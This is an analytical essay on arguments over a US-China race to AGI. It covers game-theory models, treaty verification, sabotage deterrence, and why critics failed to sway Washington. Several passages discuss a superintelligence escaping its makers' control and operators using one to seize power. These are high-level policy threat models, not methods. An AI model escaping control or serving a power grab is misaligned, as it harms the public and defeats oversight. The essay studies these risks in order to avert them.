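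Rendall and colleagues express similar reservations in their October 2026 paper. They expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could already cause a Sino-American war.

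James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions whether the winner would gain this advantage in an essay for RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues summarise him as arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that wrongly fears being disarmed could still be quick to fire in a crisis.

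### Control of the machine and control of the country

A country that escaped attack would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard that would be, but they argue that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should raise their estimate of the risk of losing control, whatever it was before. Losing control would do more harm, because the system could overpower every army in the world. It would also be more likely. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to outclass other countries' AI systems as well as their weapons, which implies that it would improve very fast and leave its makers little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

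This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects that kind of speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, support it with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of ability. Tests can show when its systems are about to pass that level, but this is useful only if the developer can then stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, so a country that refuses to stop loses most of the benefit of its own research. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them.

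People who favour racing sometimes answer that stronger AI will do safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it could help, but expect governments in a race to use most of it to get further ahead. They add that aligned AI would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they describe. People could still misuse it to seize power, and a frightened rival could still start a war. Rapid change could cause repeated social breakdowns until recovery became impossible, and competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, even if it followed their instructions.

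Katzke and Futerman think misuse of a superintelligence could destroy American democracy. The people running a machine that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against Congress, the courts and their own army. To refuse illegal orders as soldiers can, a superintelligence would need principles that outranked its operators' instructions. Working these out would take years of public argument, but a race would leave no time for it and would keep the project secret. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an adaptation of the paper for general readers, asks how courts could enforce a ruling against an agency that controlled such a machine.

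A superintelligence might make it easier for a president to become a dictator, because it might replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a president needs. American presidents have commanded weapons that could destroy whole countries for about eighty years without becoming dictators, but this precedent is not very reassuring. Nuclear weapons can't be used to arrest judges, and a president needs thousands of people to keep the arsenal working. The danger of dictatorship alone doesn't show that racing is a mistake. An American could reasonably prefer some risk of dictatorship at home to the certainty of Chinese domination, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better if the country stayed a democracy.

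### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks those who want to race what they would do after winning, a question he first raised in November 2024 in a comment on Lovely's article about the USCC. He imagines that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Everyone else then knows that AGI is possible and increasingly knows how to build it. Xi Jinping realises that he has made a terrible mistake, declares an emergency and starts a programme that will succeed within a year. For that year, the Americans have millions of AGIs to themselves.

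If the United States built AGIs first, it could use them to hack into Chinese AI programmes and do as much damage as possible. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could also share the technology to buy China off, or simply enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent. Gwern doubts that anyone has chosen among these options, or could be sure that the government would carry out the choice. He calls it "an unserious response" to say that the AGIs will think of something. If the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work, it doesn't matter who thinks of the plan. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow while the Soviet Union could not retaliate. That might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the government was never going to do it.

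Aschenbrenner's answer was to use the lead to bargain with China over limits on superintelligence. The United States tried something like this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union refused, and had its own bomb three years later. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give the United States far more leverage than a few atomic bombs did. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan would then depend on China not attacking first, and on the Americans being able to intimidate it or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

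Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach AGI would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A leader at level 30 on some scale of AI ability might dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing the leader's model or by training their own on its answers. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means being able to keep out the most determined governments. An intelligence explosion might still open a wide gap, but that is also when the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI.

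A year's lead gains the winner little unless it is decisive, and the prospect of a decisive one gives the rival every reason to act before the year begins. The racing country's best hope is therefore a lead that becomes decisive before its rival notices. The intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes might produce one, but American officials would then have to trust machines that had changed too fast for foreign intelligence services to follow, and probably too fast for their own experts.

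### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and will race only if it expects the other to race. Many people who concede that racing is dangerous think it is inevitable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

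The table shows how one state might value each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The other state values them the same way.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back should hold back too, and one that puts the chance at 40 percent should race.

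Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes racing alone better than mutual restraint. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however much the governments trust each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in whether a state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence make racing alone worse. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy and wants American dominance would prefer racing alone.

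They admit that a government can have reason to race even when it fears disaster. In their example, American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that their superintelligence will escape control and threaten human survival. The leaders build it anyway, because they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider equally bad however it turns out. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, the leaders would hold back, even if their aims were just as selfish.

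How much trust a government needs depends on what it could lose. Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing and 0 to holding back alone. (Their table appears to give the 2 to the state that holds back alone, which contradicts their text, so this calculation swaps the 2 and the 0.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever the rival is more than 11 percent likely to hold back. This is why they say that inspections could be far from perfect. But if a government feared Chinese domination far more than a close race, its payoff for holding back alone might fall from the 1 in the table above to −5. It would then have to be at least 87.5 percent sure that China would hold back. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but only an excellent system of inspections could solve it.

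Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game in four stages, starting from the view they attribute to the racers. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows how confident a state would have to be in its rival's restraint before it held back too.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
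| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| The winner may gain less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Total, and then it makes no difference |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

They warn that only the order of the numbers in the table matters. Even so, racing remains the better choice, or at least no worse, through most of their argument. Only the last stage produces a trust dilemma, and it depends on two hostile governments working together well enough to make AI safer. They subtract the dangers only where both states race, but a state racing alone could also lose control, even if it had more time. Lowering the value of racing alone for that reason would produce the dilemma more directly, making mutual restraint the best outcome without assuming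 much about cooperation.

One reader of *The Manhattan Trap* objected that Katzke and Futerman confused what is good for a country's citizens with what its government wants. Mutual restraint might be best for Americans and Chinese people, while each state, as a rational actor seeking power, would still prefer to race alone. This objection especially weakens the argument about democracy. Americans would lose if a few officials gained total power, but those officials would not, and they might be the ones deciding whether to race. Losing control of a superintelligence would threaten everyone, including officials, so it gives governments a better reason for restraint. Another reader thought that commercial incentives would restore the prisoner's dilemma. The United States can hold back only if its companies do, and a company may value a year of enormous profits more than the government values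 a safe agreement.

### What would inspectors have to find?

To find out whether a country was training a system that could become superintelligent, inspectors would need to know where its largest groups of advanced chips were and whether the owners were using them to train a new model or only to run existing ones. If inspectors learned too much about the rest of the country's computing, though, they could discover military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

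Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't found throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both, because nobody uses it yet and a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. A treaty could therefore be limited to the most advanced general systems. Outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could supplement satellite monitoring. Governments could protect their secrets by keeping training centres separate from the computers that run military AI.

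Several readers doubted that superintelligence would be so easy to distinguish. AI may improve gradually from useful products to superintelligence, with each model helping to build the next. A company training a better coding assistant might then be doing what the treaty forbade, and neither the company nor the inspectors could say when it had broken the rules. One reader also suggested that China could hide a data centre in a steel mill that already used a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware, so inspections may work for only a limited time.

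One side could break out of a treaty with a secret crash programme, as Aschenbrenner feared, only if it could build superintelligence before the other side discovered the project and responded. Suppose inspectors would take three months to discover it, and the other country would take six more to stop it or catch up. The treaty would be fairly safe if a cheat needed a year to build superintelligence, but useless if it needed six months. A country that stopped just short of superintelligence but kept all its chips and researchers would need very little time. To prevent a breakout, the agreement would have to begin earlier or limit the number of chips in one place.

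Katzke and Futerman would answer that nobody would want to cheat, because racing alone is also dangerous. That may be true now, but if researchers learned how to control superintelligence, racing alone would become more attractive, and countries might come to prefer it to mutual restraint. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, and the treaty would be weakest when the technology was safe enough to use.

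The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American organisation that takes a hard line on defence, published a blunter objection in July. The institute claims that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct during the Cold War. The Soviet record is more mixed, however. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each side inspect the other's missile sites. The comparison therefore supports insisting on inspections rather than ruling out a treaty.

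States would also need a way to punish any violations they detected. Katzke and Futerman hope, however, that little enforcement would be necessary, because the prospect of conflict would deter states from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong, perhaps severe economic sanctions, and admit that few people have made concrete proposals. Their view is more realistic, because a government willing to risk losing control of a superintelligence might well risk sanctions too.

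### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a way to prevent a race without inspections or a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They argue that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation. A rival would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of the superintelligence, so it would try to disable the project first. Since every leading country faces the same threat, they expect a stand-off like nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

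Katzke and Futerman see the threat of attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on the same threat. Under that policy, states would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM might buy time but find several weaknesses. If developers learned to protect their systems against hackers and saboteurs, bombing would be the only threat left. A government might also fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence works only if each government knows that the others are watching and takes the threat seriously, and some may not. Better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a project needed, making it harder to find and attack. They can't say whether MAIM or an open race would bring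 a greater risk of nuclear war, and they leave open whether states should try MAIM.

Sabotage also requires much of the same information as a treaty. A government has to know which data centre to attack and how far the work there has gone. If inspectors couldn't tell a superintelligence project from a commercial one, spies would probably find it even harder. Under MAIM, a government doesn't need to trust a rival's promises, but mistakes about the rival's activities become far more dangerous.

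Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, put more weight on steps a country can take by itself. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States could publish what it learns about alignment without asking for anything in return. During the Cold War it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues believe such sharing could also show that a country doesn't want a race. It needs no inspectors, and China could benefit without trusting the United States. But it does nothing to stop a government that understands the risks and races anyway.

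### What have the two governments agreed?

The US and Chinese governments had held official talks on AI before *The Manhattan Trap* appeared. They met in Geneva in May 2024, but China sent mainly diplomats and the talks stalled. On 16 November that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the USCC recommended its AGI programme.

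The Lima statement deals with a real danger. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union had a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to launch, and that a nuclear power that was falling behind might be tempted to build something similar. But the promise required little of either leader and placed no limits on developing AI. Outsiders also can't verify it, since the software would be deep inside each country's command system. Biden and Xi showed that they could agree on a risk both already understood, which is a smaller step than agreeing not to build superintelligence.

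Scientists went further at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024. A group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. This comes much closer to what Katzke and Futerman want, because a ban on AI that improves itself would block the usual route to an intelligence explosion. The scientists could not bind their governments, but they showed that experts from both countries could describe the danger in the same terms.

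In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a new dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November, and in early October it was too soon to say whether the governments would meet that deadline. AI Frontiers had called for such a dialogue in April 2025, in which officials and technical experts from both countries would work out how to verify an agreement. If China sends engineers this time, the two sides could at least discuss what each would let the other inspect.

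## Why did the critiques change so little?

In February 2023, Jeffrey Ding advised the USCC to "keep calm" and avoid overhyping China's scientific abilities. Twenty-one months later, all twelve commissioners approved a report whose top recommendation was a Manhattan Project for AGI. Washington seems to have largely ignored the critics. Some of what they wanted did happen, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with them.

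### What influence would have looked like

If the critiques had influenced officials, a commission might have cited them, or a senator might have stopped using an argument after an expert rebutted it. A policy change alone isn't enough to show influence, since officials can reach a critic's conclusion for other reasons.

Ding had an unusually good chance to be heard. He told the USCC that its 2022 report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. He said the commission received many proposals for action, but doing nothing was sometimes defensible and even agreeable policies could backfire. That September, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that claims that American rules would let China race ahead "do not hold water". He asked both bodies to support reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, so that it could provide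 more balanced comparisons of the two countries.

The commission's AGI proposal went against this advice, but that doesn't show that the commissioners had considered and rejected the case against an AGI race. The February hearing was about education and the workforce. Ding never mentioned AGI to either body, and he told both that his argument had less bearing on military power. A commissioner could have accepted everything he said about cloud computing and engineering degrees and still feared that AGI could defeat any army.

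Most of the critics who did write about AGI wrote too late to affect the commission's vote. Lovely's check of the report, Tegmark's statement on it and *The Manhattan Trap* all came out after the vote. Futerman's post and Tegmark's essay on the entente came out earlier, but neither was addressed to the commission.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared. The witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and several senators then took up the idea. One speaker warned against adopting China's regulations because a state-driven approach would harm the public. Eric Schmidt had used China as an argument against regulation for the opposite reason, that it supposedly regulated too little, so correcting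 one of these pictures of China would have left the other intact.

The language had not softened by May 2025, when Sam Altman returned to the Senate. According to Abiri, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". A year later Bernie Sanders called for cooperation at his event with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The following week, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent. Officials could evidently reject the critics' position in public and still do some of what they asked.

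Congress does not appear to have funded the AGI programme. Rendall and colleagues still called it a recommendation in October 2026. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. The critics deserve little credit for the lack of funding. Private companies were already spending so much on data centres that a government project had become less necessary, and several of Trump's advisers didn't believe AGI was close.

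Voters were less keen on racing than politicians were. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours caution, asked Americans whether they preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI or moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which must have made it more attractive. The poll came before most of the critiques, so it shows that the critiques had a potential audience, but not that they persuaded anyone.

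### What Biden's officials told Axios

The best-known account of what senior officials believed is in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published two days before Trump's inauguration. It reported that, whatever Biden's officials said in public, every background conversation with them came back to China. The column paraphrased them as saying that "nothing else matters" and described them as "unusually blunt" that they calculated every move and risk to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

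That last line is the reporters' summary of what unnamed people told them, although Transformer later repeated it without the word "basically". The reporters also wrote that the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, so China was not their only concern. People about to hand over to a more hawkish administration may also have wanted to sound tough. But their export controls fit the account well.

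Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios on the record that he wanted the United States to beat China on the technology and in setting the rules for its use. He also thought that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework, as governments had done with nuclear weapons. The column then predicts that there won't be one winner, because both countries will have very advanced AI and each will soon match the other's advances through research, hacking or spying, as Russia did with the atomic and hydrogen bombs. It isn't clear whether this prediction was Sullivan's or the reporters'.

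Several critics had made much the same argument that no lead would last, and they expected it to undermine the case for racing. Yet here it appears in a column about the need to stay ahead. A person can evidently believe that no lead will last and still want one, perhaps because even a short lead seems better than none. So refuting the idea of a permanent advantage may have influenced officials less than the critics hoped.

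A year later, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. This was consistent with what he had told Axios. He already agreed with the critics that the two governments should talk about safety, but he didn't think talking meant giving up the race.

### Did companies keep the story alive?

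Many critics blame the technology industry. In 2019, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, identified the industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest proponents of the "AI arms race". More recently, the institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* called the framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage.

Transformer's May 2026 investigation makes this case in the most detail. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the investigation's author, Transformer's editor and one other researcher. The article and the paper are therefore largely the same research, so neither independently confirms the other.

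The investigation's funding also matters. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. The foundation gave money to organisations close to Biden's China policy, so it is part of the story. To its credit, the article acknowledges this, but it examines the companies at much greater length than the foundation.

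The evidence about the companies begins in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers then used the rivalry to argue for more defence spending on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

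In a 2023 essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He was answering people who thought the greatest risk was extinction. If losing to China is the worst thing that can happen, any safety rule that slows American companies is itself dangerous.

OpenAI, which had told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", used the race argument for more purposes in Trump's second term. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. A super PAC launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz then raised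 over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

All this shows that companies thought the argument would help them, but not that it worked or that they didn't believe it. Citing China doesn't always get a policy through, although Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The commission cited China in support of its AGI programme, which doesn't seem to have gone ahead. Supporters of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws also cited China, and the ban failed.

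Companies also used the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports so that democracies could stay ahead, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. On that definition, someone can consistently favor selling advanced chips to China and oppose regulation in order to beat China, so The New Republic is too quick to call these positions inconsistent and conclude that the real motive must be money. But when "winning" can mean either denying China chips or selling them to it, evidence about what Beijing wants can't refute both versions of the race argument.

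### The fight over SB 1047

The campaign against SB 1047, California's bill on safety tests for powerful models, is the best-documented case of companies citing China to oppose a safety law, but even in this case it is hard to tell what the argument achieved.

Andreessen Horowitz made the claim most bluntly. Its website warned that the bill would let China take the lead and, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, provided a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, on 21 August to oppose the bill. In a passage quoted by NDTV, the company argued that federal rules would serve the country better than state ones and help the US keep its advantage "against countries like China".

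Concern about China was only one of the objections to the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents also thought its language was vague, feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models, and expected the bill to hurt start-ups and open-source developers. The opponents included companies and well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun.

The legislature passed the bill anyway, so the China argument did not persuade most California legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message doesn't mention China, and the word "race" appears only once, in the phrase "as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

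In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored where a system would be used and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He explicitly rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security.

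The governor came closest to the race narrative when he worried about curtailing innovation and noted, with some pride, that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But he may have been worried about those companies leaving for Texas rather than about competition with China.

However, a veto message contains only the reasons a governor is willing to defend in public. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) adds that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and that Newsom announced plans to work with Fei-Fei Li and other experts when he vetoed it. The opponents clearly had access to him, and may have won him over with arguments about start-ups and liability, or simply with their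 importance to California, while keeping the China argument for the public. The veto of SB 1047 is therefore better evidence of the industry's political strength than of the race narrative's power.

Later events support this reading. In 2025, after R1 had greatly increased talk of a Chinese threat, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that relied more on disclosure. The New Republic reports that Trump, in an executive order, attacked SB 53 as "burdensome" and said the country was in a "race with our adversaries". If fear of China had stopped SB 1047, SB 53 should have been harder to pass. The new bill's lighter requirements for companies seem to have mattered more.

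### Officials who already believed it

When the essays of 2024 appeared, American officials had been trying for years to stay ahead of China in technology. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine", under which the United States sought to stay several generations ahead in advanced technology, especially semiconductors and AI. Officials would put a "high fence" around a "small yard" of technologies they considered critical to security.

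Paul Triolo writes in the Cairo Review that in 2021 and 2022 people in Washington first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then focused on the risk that China might gain strategic advantages if it reached AGI first. By his account, the critics of 2024 were arguing against a policy that officials had already built institutions and careers around.

Both parties believed that America had to stay ahead of China in AI. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called for safeguards on AI and said that America, not China, must lead its development. That June, another of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* columns called the fear of losing AI supremacy to China a "rare belief shared" by Biden and Trump. Because the parties agreed, neither had much to gain by taking up the critics' case, and a politician who did so risked looking weak on China.

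It is also hard to talk someone out of fearing a total loss. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret AGI programme. The official also believes that an American programme would prevent a Chinese victory, and that such a victory would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the American programme. Racing is then worthwhile as long as the chance of a Chinese programme is above 1 percent. If a careful search finds nothing, and this cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were, the chance is still about 2.4 percent, so the official should still want to race.

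Now suppose the official also accepts that racing adds a 2 percent chance of losing control of AI, which would be just as bad as a Chinese victory. The expected harm from that risk is twice the programme's cost. Together, the harm and the cost come to three times the programme's cost, while the expected benefit is only 2.4 times, so the official should no longer want to race. With stakes this high, even a small risk of disaster from racing can change the official's decision, which good evidence about China couldn't do. This suggests that the safety researchers had a more promising argument than the China scholars. But the argument works only if officials take loss of control as seriously as defeat, and Bengio had already predicted that they would find the risk too speculative.

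Officials' belief in the AGI race can't be the whole explanation, because official policy did change. Under Trump, the White House let Nvidia sell China chips that Biden's officials would have withheld, and Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. Officials gave up the AGI version of the story, but they adopted a commercial version of the rivalry rather than the critics' proposals.

### A divided safety movement

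A congressional aide who asked AI safety experts about China in 2024 could have received opposite answers. Aschenbrenner had worked on controlling superhuman AI, as had many people who thought his essay was dangerous. Some people in the AI safety movement wanted a responsible company or country to reach superintelligence first, because they thought someone was bound to build it. Others wanted nobody to build it until people knew how to control it.

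The first group had better connections in Washington. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces key work on the chip controls to Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. They were among several people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, and helped pay for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic, whose chief executive became the best-known advocate of the entente strategy.

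So some of the money and people that might have gone into opposing the race narrative went into helping contain China. But the organizations that received the money promoted different views. At CSET, Helen Toner argued that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate, while William Hannas warned that Americans were overlooking Chinese research on general AI. Amodei took the name of his entente strategy from RAND, which later published Ding's case for treating the competition as a marathon.

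Containing China also differs somewhat from racing it. Someone who wants AI to develop slowly could support chip controls because they slow one of the two leading countries, or because a larger lead might give American laboratories time for safety work. Anthropic backed the controls and also cautiously supported SB 1047, so it did not treat the Chinese threat as a reason to reject every safety law. Others in the movement thought the controls declared hostility and would start an arms race. Both groups could call themselves advocates of caution, which must have confused outsiders.

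The split may help explain why Tegmark's and Futerman's arguments had so little effect. It explains much less of what happened to the China scholars, most of whom were outside the safety movement and had their own expertise.

### Critics with incompatible reasons

The critics as a whole were even more divided than the safety movement. Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three groups by what they expect from AI. One group expects that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower all the others (the "dominance doctrine"). Another expects that humanity will lose control of superintelligence (the "extinction doctrine"). The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic or military order (the "replacement doctrine").

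The main critics of the race came from different groups, or tried to argue across them.

| Critic | Could AI soon overturn the balance of power? | Main reason not to race to AGI | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Unlikely, since adoption takes decades | Being first matters less than wide use | Train more engineers and help small firms adopt AI |
| Tegmark | Yes, and people would lose control of it | Everyone loses if anyone finishes | Set safety standards and build only controllable tools |
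| Katzke and Futerman | Assume that it could | A race invites attack, loss of control and tyranny | Agree with China not to build superintelligence |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Perhaps at some point | The story is false and could make itself true | Drop the story and cooperate with China |

Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Tegmark's expectations were therefore closer to Aschenbrenner's than to Ding's. An official who believed Ding would have had little reason to share Tegmark's alarm, while one who believed Tegmark could hardly have followed Ding's advice to keep calm. The second official might also have noticed that spreading AI through the economy as quickly as possible would make more money for the companies trying to build AGI.

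Critics disagreed about how close and how powerful AGI was, which made it easy for supporters of the race narrative to reply to them. Whenever safety researchers said that AGI was close and enormously powerful, they strengthened the claim that it would be terrible for China to have it first. Other critics said that AI was an ordinary technology, which weakened the case for the safety rules and treaties that the safety researchers wanted.

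But people with incompatible reasons often win political fights together. Some opponents of SB 1047 said it would concentrate power in a few rich technology companies, while three of those companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also opposed it. Advocates of beating China disagreed about whether to sell it chips. These coalitions held together because their members wanted the same immediate result, such as a veto. The critics of the race could have united against the USCC's proposal, since all of them had reasons to reject it, but no single vote brought them together and nobody organised them.

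### Who was reading, and for how long?

Many of the critiques appeared in places that officials seldom read. Futerman posted *Against Aschenbrenner* on a forum under a pseudonym, and Ding published his measurements of China's diffusion deficit in an academic journal. The race narrative reached a wider audience. Helberg told Reuters that China was racing to AGI, and Ivanka Trump shared *Situational Awareness* on social media. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

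Some of the race's advocates could also talk directly to the people in charge. Sullivan told Axios that Andreessen, an investor, had urged him to think about more than the risks of AI, and to care whether the world's AI applications ran on American technology or another country's. Sullivan called this "actually a very fair point". Direct records of an argument impressing a senior official are rare, and there seems to be no comparable one involving a critic of the race.

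Obscurity is a better explanation for some critiques than for others. Hardly anyone in Congress probably read Futerman's post, but Ding spoke to the commission and the Senate in person, and he and his co-authors had argued for regulation in Foreign Affairs, a magazine for foreign policymakers. There is little sign that this larger audience gave Ding's arguments much more influence than Futerman's. Publicity also doesn't guarantee agreement. Andreessen disliked the Biden administration so much that he called his talks with its officials "absolutely horrifying", even though one official thought he had made a fair point.

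The critics also had little time, because R1 came out 230 days after *Situational Awareness*. Partway through that period, two weeks before the USCC published its report, Americans elected Trump. Officials in the outgoing administration who might have been open to cooperation with China could do little more about it, and the new White House wanted fewer rules. After R1 came out, critics who had pointed to Chinese weakness had to explain a strong Chinese model before anyone would listen to the rest of their argument. Katzke and Futerman were especially unlucky, because they promoted their paper the day after R1's release.

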